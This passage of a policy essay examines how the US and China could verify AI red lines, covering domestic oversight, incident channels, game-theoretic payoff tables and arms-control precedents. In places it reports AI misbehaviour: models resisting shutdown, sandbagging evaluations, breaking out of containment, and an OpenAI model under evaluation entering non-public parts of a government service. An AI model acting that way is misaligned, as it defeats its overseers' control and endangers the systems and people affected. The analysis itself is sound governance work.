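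Brazil and Argentina had advantages that Washington and Beijing lack. Neither had nuclear weapons, and their new civilian governments wanted to end the rivalry. Their inspectors also measure uranium, so inspectors from either country get the same result with the same scale. Two governments that tested the same AI model could still disagree about whether it "substantially" helps a weapons designer.

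### What a Chinese observer can see in the United States

No American agency has general power to approve or block the release of a model, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which describes both countries' systems as of June 2026. The Commerce Department did use export law to bar foreigners from one Anthropic model, Fable 5, but that was a single order. CAISI has most of the government's testing expertise, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models.

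An executive order of June 2026 set up a more formal process for assessing models' cyber abilities. National security agencies, working with CAISI, use a classified benchmark to decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. A Chinese official therefore knows that the tests exist but not what they contain or where the threshold lies. Administration officials also reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while agencies carried out the order. The CAISI evaluations described earlier were all of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison, so they are little help in judging how strictly Washington treats its own companies.

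The testing closest to the red line on weapons is even less visible. Since April 2024, the national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they would help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

U.S. state laws reveal more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The risks it covers include expert help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. These resemble several of the Beijing red lines, but SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion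 in damage. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds. The incident reports are confidential, and foreigners will see only an anonymized annual summary of them, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks too, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Until those audits begin, a Chinese official must rely on what the companies report and what outsiders find.

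Some of those outsiders now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station permanently in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

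Outsiders with this kind of access have already contradicted the companies that granted it. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is some of the best public evidence on the self-improvement red line. At OpenAI, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

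Chinese officials can read these assessments for free, while American officials get nothing similar about DeepSeek or Moonshot. But the assessors are mostly American, need the company's permission, and cannot see what a government agency does with its own copy of a model.

### What an American observer can see in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, legally requires companies to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, Brian Tse of Concordia AI complains that the world has more rules for the safety of dumplings than for AI, and holds up China's system as an example for other countries.

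The technical standard that Chinese regulators issued for the assessment in February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion of state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct such as copyright infringement, harm to people's privacy or health, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. None of the 31 covers a model copying itself, attacking a network, seeking power or deceiving its developers.

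Testers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. That threshold may be good enough for checking whether a chatbot is polite, but if it were applied to a red line on weapons, a model could cross the line in 100 out of 1,000 answers and still pass.

The rules also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company doesn't have to register a model it builds and keeps for its own staff, so the filing system misses internal deployment, which the Beijing red lines cover. The CAC also has ties to the Communist Party through Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, who is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

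Another Chinese document addresses the red lines more directly. In September 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee, with CAC guidance, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control, and it grades risks by severity. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. Because the framework is guidance, an observer can learn from it which dangers officials recognize but not whether anyone has tested a particular model for them.

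An observer looking for model testing in China would turn to research institutes. In February 2025, China announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to the Western safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies and does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier AI risks, published in July 2025. Asia Society found that CnAISDA has good relations with leading Chinese developers, but that its testers work less closely with them than testers at the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do with American developers.

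In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary commitments that cover safety testing. Moonshot's decision to filter hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro was voluntary too. Outsiders can read such commitments; *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. But without access like METR's, it is much harder for outsiders to learn whether a company has kept its word.

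An auditor who applied one standard to both countries would probably fail both, because China's CAC can stop a release but mostly tests for content, while the US agency CAISI tests for dangerous abilities but can't stop a release. Asia Society describes this as a gap between expertise and authority on both sides.

### When the government is the violator

Even a well-designed regulator works for the state. If the state has ordered a breach, its regulator will certify the model anyway, so a rival cannot rely on the certificate.

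How much this matters depends on who is likely to breach the line. Suppose that Washington thinks there is a 15 percent chance that a Chinese company has crossed a red line against its government's wishes, and a 5 percent chance that the government ordered it to. The Chinese regulator catches nine in ten breaches of the first kind and none of the second. If it reports a clean result, Washington's suspicion should fall from 20 percent to

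(0.15 × 0.1 + 0.05) / (0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 7.5 percent.

If the two figures are swapped, so that a government order is three times as likely as a company acting alone, the same clean result lowers suspicion only to about 16 percent. Domestic oversight is therefore valuable for the lines that governments want their companies to respect.

| Beijing red line | Would a government want its own developers to cross it? | What a rival gains from domestic oversight |
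|---|---|---|
| Replication | Rarely, because the copies could escape its control too | A lot |
| Self-improvement | Often, because it speeds up research | Little |
| Power seeking | Rarely | A lot |
| Weapons | Not in public products, but perhaps in a military laboratory | A lot for public products, little for secret programs |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, for its intelligence agencies | Little |
| Deception | Not of its own officials, but perhaps of foreign inspectors | Some |

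Some evidence suggests that the United States and China share interests. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the planned talks with Beijing as an effort to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's framework lists misuse for weapons among its risks. Neither government wants a terrorist to learn how to make a pathogen from a chatbot, whether the chatbot is American or Chinese.

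For the other lines, a rival would need evidence that does not pass through the government it suspects. The IAEA's own samples provided such evidence in North Korea. In AI, it would have to come from the rival's own tests, whistleblowers or intelligence.

### Military exemptions, weak regulators and redactions

Many countries leave defense out of their AI rules. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across its sample and left defense out of its count, because governments often regulate it through documents they don't publish. To an outsider, an unpublished document "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

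The exemption matters in both leading countries. Since 2018 the Chinese military has run local teams that watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users, so a model that the CAC has cleared may also have a military version. The 2023 certification design covers only civilian AI. Registering models when companies train them would partly solve this, since companies, not armies, now build the largest ones. The foreign auditor would then know that the original model existed, but not what the army did to it afterward. Registration would also miss any model the army trained itself.

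A regulator can also grow too close to the companies it regulates. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA, whose judgment most of the world trusted, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Mutual recognition spread the FAA's mistake to other countries, but they could still withdraw their trust. After the second crash, China grounded the model two days before the United States did.

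AI regulators also face political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because Burns had worked at Anthropic. A Chinese regulator would find it even harder to defy the party leadership, since China has no separation of powers to protect it. A foreign auditor should therefore put more weight on what a regulator has done, such as stopping a profitable release, than on its legal independence.

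The best-supported objection to relying on a rival's domestic oversight is secrecy. In its November assessment, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers have to take the conclusion on trust, and Chinese readers have less reason to do so than American ones. Brazil and Argentina solved this problem by exchanging nuclear inspectors. The equivalent for AI would be to put a Chinese assessor inside Anthropic and an American one inside DeepSeek, which neither government seems likely to allow soon.

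Dong proposes a more modest remedy of replicable third-party tests and records that the developer doesn't hold alone. A regulator could publish a test's method and result while keeping the model private. Foreign experts could then judge whether the method is sound and run it on public models to see whether it gives sensible answers.

### Incident reports

Incident reports could let each government check the other's honesty over time. After their Washington summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither announcement defines an incident or specifies what either side must disclose.

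At a discussion in October, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that another participant, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. A record of incidents would supply some of that data. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American policy institute IAPS, proposes that the two countries consult after each incident and review it together, in a structure adapted from their existing talks on military accidents at sea.

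Suppose that American investigators privately know of ten serious incidents at Chinese companies, and Beijing reports eight of them through the channel. If the ten are typical, Beijing is disclosing about 80 percent of all its incidents, including those Washington has never heard of. With only ten cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. The estimate also fails if Beijing can guess which incidents Washington knows about and reports only those, so a government using this check would have to keep its list secret.

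### Can the two countries' testers learn from each other?

Exchanges between testing bodies require less trust than inspections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that sharing ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering pathogens or evading human control, would be among the most valuable results of talks with China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also suggests sharing techniques for keeping models inside safe environments. It favors a "parallel" approach, in which neither country makes its own safety work conditional on the other's. This removes the incentive to bargain, but neither side promises anything the other could verify.

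Scholars have started to compare how the United States and China regulate frontier AI. Researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Fudan University met to do so on March 10, 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The first government dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of American administration. Asia Society attributes this to diplomats running the dialogue without the institutions that understand the models.

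The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends laboratories samples whose contents they don't know, and only those that identify the chemicals correctly may analyze evidence for it. Laboratories in both China and the United States have qualified. AI testers could be checked in a similar way. A neutral group could take an open-weight model, secretly train some copies to hide a dangerous ability, and send a mixture of altered and unaltered copies to CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each would report which copies it thought were dangerous. The results would show both governments how often the other's testers miss a problem or raise a false alarm, and no one would have to hand over a secret model.

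## What can a red line do without verification?

None of the checks described so far operates between the United States and China. If the two governments agreed on a red line tomorrow, each would have to rely on the other's promise to keep it. That promise would be more credible for red lines that a state would gain less by crossing.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose that states A and B have promised not to build a certain kind of system. If only one of them builds it, that state gains an advantage worth 3 and the other loses 3. If both build it, the advantages cancel out. Suppose also that each state that builds the system has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and would lose 50 if that happened. Crossing the line then carries an average loss of 5. In each cell, A's result comes first.

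| Losing control | B keeps the line | B crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the line | 0, 0 | −3, −2 |
| A crosses it | −2, −3 | −5, −5 |

If B keeps the line, A gets 0 by keeping it and −2 by crossing. If B crosses, A gets −3 by keeping the line and −5 by crossing. A does better by keeping the line whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Neither government needs inspectors to stop the other from cheating, but each still has to supervise its own developers, who can lose control of a system by accident.

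Cyberattacks are different because a hacking model mostly endangers other people. Suppose a state that crosses this line loses only 1 on average, through retaliation or the theft of its tools, and everything else stays the same.

| Cyberattacks | B keeps the line | B crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the line | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A crosses it | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Now A does better by crossing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cross and end up with −1, although both would prefer 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise doesn't change these payoffs. Inspections would change them by adding a likely loss from getting caught, as in the inspection game, but that loss would have to raise the amount subtracted from a state's payoff for crossing from 1 to more than 3.

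### When leaders disagree about the risk

In both tables, a state crosses the line if the advantage is larger than its own expected loss. With an advantage of 3 and a loss of 50 in a disaster, it crosses if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 3/50, or 6 percent. A leader who thinks the chance is 2 percent expects a loss of only 1 from disaster, so for that leader the table for losing control has the same numbers as the table for cyberattacks.

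Two rivals may disagree about the risk. If A's leader puts it at 10 percent and B's at 2 percent, A keeps the line and B crosses it. A then loses 3, and if A is right about the risk, B loses 2 as well. Inspectors could tell A that B had crossed, but they couldn't change B's mind, whereas evidence about the danger might. For lines of this kind, a government could gain more by showing its rival how its own systems had escaped control than by asking to inspect the rival's.

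A larger prize also moves the break-even point. If the advantage were worth 30, a leader would cross the line unless the chance of disaster exceeded 60 percent. Many American officials and executives seem to think the prize is very large. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Donald Trump: "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much in global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

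Chinese leaders speak of the danger more readily than Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for constant refinement of measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. It also describes version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, which covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed in evaluations or broke out of containment.

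These statements are weak evidence that Beijing sees the first table and Washington the second, because MIRI favors a treaty and chose statements that suggest China would join one. Officials can also make speeches without giving anything up, and what people give up is a better sign of what they believe. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company was easing off too. Neither executive had a promise from China, so they apparently thought that their own risk justified some delay. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either company gave up.

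Among the Beijing lines, replication and power seeking fit the first table for almost any leader, and cyberattacks fit the second. Self-improvement could fit either, because it offers perhaps the largest advantage and experts disagree widely about its danger. A change in beliefs would matter most for this line.

### What a promise changes

A political norm, a shared expectation about what states should and shouldn't do, can affect behavior in several ways even when nobody inspects.

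Two governments that have named a limit can plan with it in mind. If officials learn that a rival's model has broken out of a sandbox, they know whether the rival regards this as an accident or as normal practice. The limit also helps officials who want stricter rules at home. A regulator trying to stop a profitable release has a stronger case if the head of state has already endorsed the limit abroad.

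Once a head of state has publicly accepted a red line, employees, journalists and foreign governments can use those words against the government. After the 2015 US-China pledge against commercial cyber theft, FireEye's analysts could sort break-ins by whether they appeared to violate the pledge, even if they couldn't prove a violation. A red line also makes it harder for an accused state to admit the act and call it legitimate. It usually has to deny the act, so it can't openly use the forbidden weapon to intimidate anyone.

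These effects add to the expected loss from crossing the line. In the cyberattack table, suppose a breach has a 30 percent chance of becoming public and the damage to the state's reputation would be 4. The norm then adds 1.2 to the expected loss of 1, for a total of 2.2. This is still below the advantage of 3, so the state crosses the line. It would keep to the line if the chance of exposure rose to just over 50 percent. Whistleblowers, intelligence and independent researchers therefore strengthen a norm even when there are no inspectors.

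### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best test of an unverified ban, because it covers a whole class of weapons and has been in force since 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

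The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and violated it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed weapons from anthrax, smallpox, plague and other diseases. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, later described a program that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a breach the next year, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the size of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

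The best example for critics of unverified agreements is a ban without inspectors that failed to stop the largest offensive biological weapons program in history. The program's scale stayed hidden for about fifteen years, until a defector exposed it.

Richard Nixon had given up offensive biological weapons in 1969, before the Convention existed and without any Soviet promise. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that American research might show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States probably lost little by giving them up alone. In terms of the payoff tables, American leaders thought the weapons would do their country more harm than good, while Soviet leaders thought the opposite about their own.

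Members later tried to add verification. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not make cheating easier to detect and would endanger military and commercial secrets. In the American view, the draft thus met neither of the two requirements that Coe and Vaynman identify for monitoring. An earlier attempt at inspection had also failed. A 1992 arrangement for visits among Russia, Britain and the United States collapsed within a few years, and outsiders have never seen Russia's military laboratories.

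The norm against biological weapons nevertheless survived. Nearly 190 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and none claims a right to such weapons. The US State Department has concluded in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs, which both governments deny. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He could propose this only because the ban still existed 24 years after Washington rejected the verification protocol.

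It is hard to say how much the norm against biological weapons achieved, because most members of the Biological Weapons Convention never wanted them. Biological weapons are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own side. A hacking model is precise and useful every day, and a state can easily deny using it. An unverified red line on cyberattacks will therefore probably do worse than the unverified ban on biological weapons.

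### The nuclear taboo

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although no general treaty forbids the nuclear powers to do so. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although neither had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

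Tannenwald traces the change through American decision-making. In the early 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the special stigma around atomic weapons as an obstacle and wanted to destroy it. Eisenhower said publicly in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons as one would use a bullet. Protest movements, allied governments and non-nuclear states kept the stigma alive. By the Gulf War, American officials hardly considered nuclear use, and Tannenwald thinks most had come to see it as simply wrong.

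Other scholars give more weight to practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons, including the fear that one nuclear attack would make the next more likely. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in survey experiments that many Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that saved enough American soldiers. The taboo may therefore be stronger among officials than among voters, and weaker than the long record of non-use suggests.

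The main difficulty in applying the nuclear taboo to AI is that the taboo concerns an act everyone would notice within minutes. Every government can see that no one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and each year of non-use strengthens the taboo. If a state secretly trained a forbidden AI model, other governments could still believe that no one had broken the rule. The taboo also took decades to form, after the bombing of two cities had shown what the weapons do, whereas AI models become obsolete in months. Tannenwald's history is more encouraging about who can create a norm, since campaigners with no power to inspect anything helped create the taboo. The Global Call's organizers are trying something similar.

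Tannenwald also warns that a line around one weapon can make the weapons it doesn't cover look acceptable, even when they are nearly as destructive. An agreement that AI must never launch nuclear missiles could similarly make it easier to hand other lethal decisions to AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have made three agreements that bear on red lines, but neither side has announced any way to check compliance with them.

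In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI lists the agreement among its promising signals because Xi agreed in public. An inspector would find the promise almost impossible to check, because nuclear command systems are among any state's most closely guarded secrets. Even someone who watched an officer give the order wouldn't know how much the officer had relied on AI.

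The promise mostly fits the first payoff table, because a launch by faulty software could destroy the state that owned the software. But a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, known in the West as Dead Hand, but left the final decision to officers in a bunker. A state that becomes more afraid of a first strike could therefore start to see an advantage in breaking the promise.

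The second agreement came from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments nevertheless created a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The White House fact sheet called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry called it an AI dialogue. The ministry's one-page statement, which ABC News described as light on details, also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

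U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's summary mentioned neither. Neither government said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

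According to EconoTimes, in June 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing internal training and evaluation got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American spies. A prompt call over the channel could calm them, and a company that had made a mistake would want to make one, but a state that had ordered the break-in could make the same call. The channel will therefore work better if the caller also hands over logs, which would be a small, voluntary form of verification.

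### Shenzhen: one understanding, several wordings

The third agreement followed a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Bessent gave the American account on CNBC the next day, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He described it in three ways:

- People should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
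- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

The first of these lines would cover a drone that picks its own target and an air-defense gun that fires at an incoming missile, while the other two might cover only the decision to begin an offensive. A government gains little from letting software start a war, so it has good reason to keep to the narrow version on its own. But waiting for human approval slows a drone or gun, so an unverified promise to keep to the broad version would face the incentives in the cyberattack table.

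The Chinese account is vaguer and doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that the leaders favored at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of the technology. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

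Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If Beijing deployed a fully autonomous weapon next year, it could truthfully say that its own published account contained no promise not to.

Domestic rules may be a better guide to whether the understanding matters. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Brookings. A Chinese official could look for Bessent's wording in American military rules, and an American official could ask Beijing to publish the Chinese equivalent. Published rules don't prove that an army follows them, but they bind officers, who can be punished for breaking them. The June order also directs agencies to end contracts with AI firms that repeatedly limit how the government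 uses their products, so a developer that tried to enforce a red line on its own military customers could lose those customers.

### Did the Global Call's deadline produce anything?

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. By December 5, no group of governments had adopted a list of forbidden AI behaviors like the one from Beijing. The closest matches to the campaign's examples are the promise on nuclear decisions, which came ten months before the campaign began, and the understanding in Shenzhen. Both concern what armed forces do with AI, not replication, deception or other ways a system itself might misbehave.

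The United Nations can't meet the deadline. Its Global Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027, and Brookings notes that the Dialogue's mandate covers no sessions after that. The UN's scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought recommendations would politicize its evidence. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project that Brookings describes as part of an alternative structure for governing AI. It may become a place to negotiate red lines, but the United States has shown little interest in giving it that role.

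The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the most concrete new text. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's report, *AI firns sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Because each signatory decides when testing is appropriate, an outsider could hardly ever show that one had broken its promise to test.

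The Paris Call is therefore weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention in one important respect, because it doesn't define a breach. The Convention did, so Yeltsin was admitting to a breach in 1992. The Global Call's campaign may have influenced how leaders now talk about human control, but the timing alone can't show this, since Xi and Biden were already using such language in 2024.

### False assurance or first step?

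Critics worry first that governments will trust unverified red lines. A government that trusts a rival's promise may spend less on defenses or intelligence and notice a breach later. The Soviet case only partly supports this fear. American officials were still watching, and they publicly accused the Soviet Union of a breach within a year of the Sverdlovsk leak, but they greatly underestimated its bioweapons program until scientists defected.

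The other worry is that only one side will keep the promise. An unverified promise constrains a country more when its employees can talk to journalists, outside assessors work inside its companies and its courts can stop an agency. A red line that both governments signed could therefore bind only American laboratories in practice. Critics in Beijing could answer that they cannot see American military and intelligence programs any better than Washington can see Chinese ones.

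Both camps can cite the history of nuclear testing. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty or inspections. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, which it must have prepared while the other two were still observing the pause. The United States didn't resume atmospheric tests until the following April. Critics see this as proof that unverified restraint benefits the side that cheats. Yet in 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, and it has lasted. The pause had shown that they could go almost three years without testing, and each could detect the forbidden explosions from its own territory.

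Defenders of unverified red lines argue that a promise gives later negotiators something to verify. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but provided no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention added them 72 years later. The 1970s limits on underground nuclear tests likewise came into force only after the Joint Verification Experiments. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, made a similar case for the September summit, telling ABC News that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the two countries more durable.

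Verification doesn't always follow a promise. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after half a century. The precedents where verification succeeded involved something physical to measure, either chemical stocks or ground shaking. Biological weapons offered much less to measure, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a few cells. A behavioral red line is more like the biological case. A promise may make governments more willing to accept inspectors, but it can't provide a test that inspectors would trust.

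Whether an unverified line does more harm than good also depends on what a state gives up to comply. The Biological Weapons Convention allows vaccines, protective equipment and other defensive work, so a member that suspected cheating could keep preparing to defend itself. A ban on using AI to attack hospitals or power grids would likewise let each government keep building hacking models to find and repair flaws in its own networks. Under a ban on having models capable of such attacks, a government that complied would lose this defense against a rival that cheated, and it would have no way to know whether its rival was cheating.
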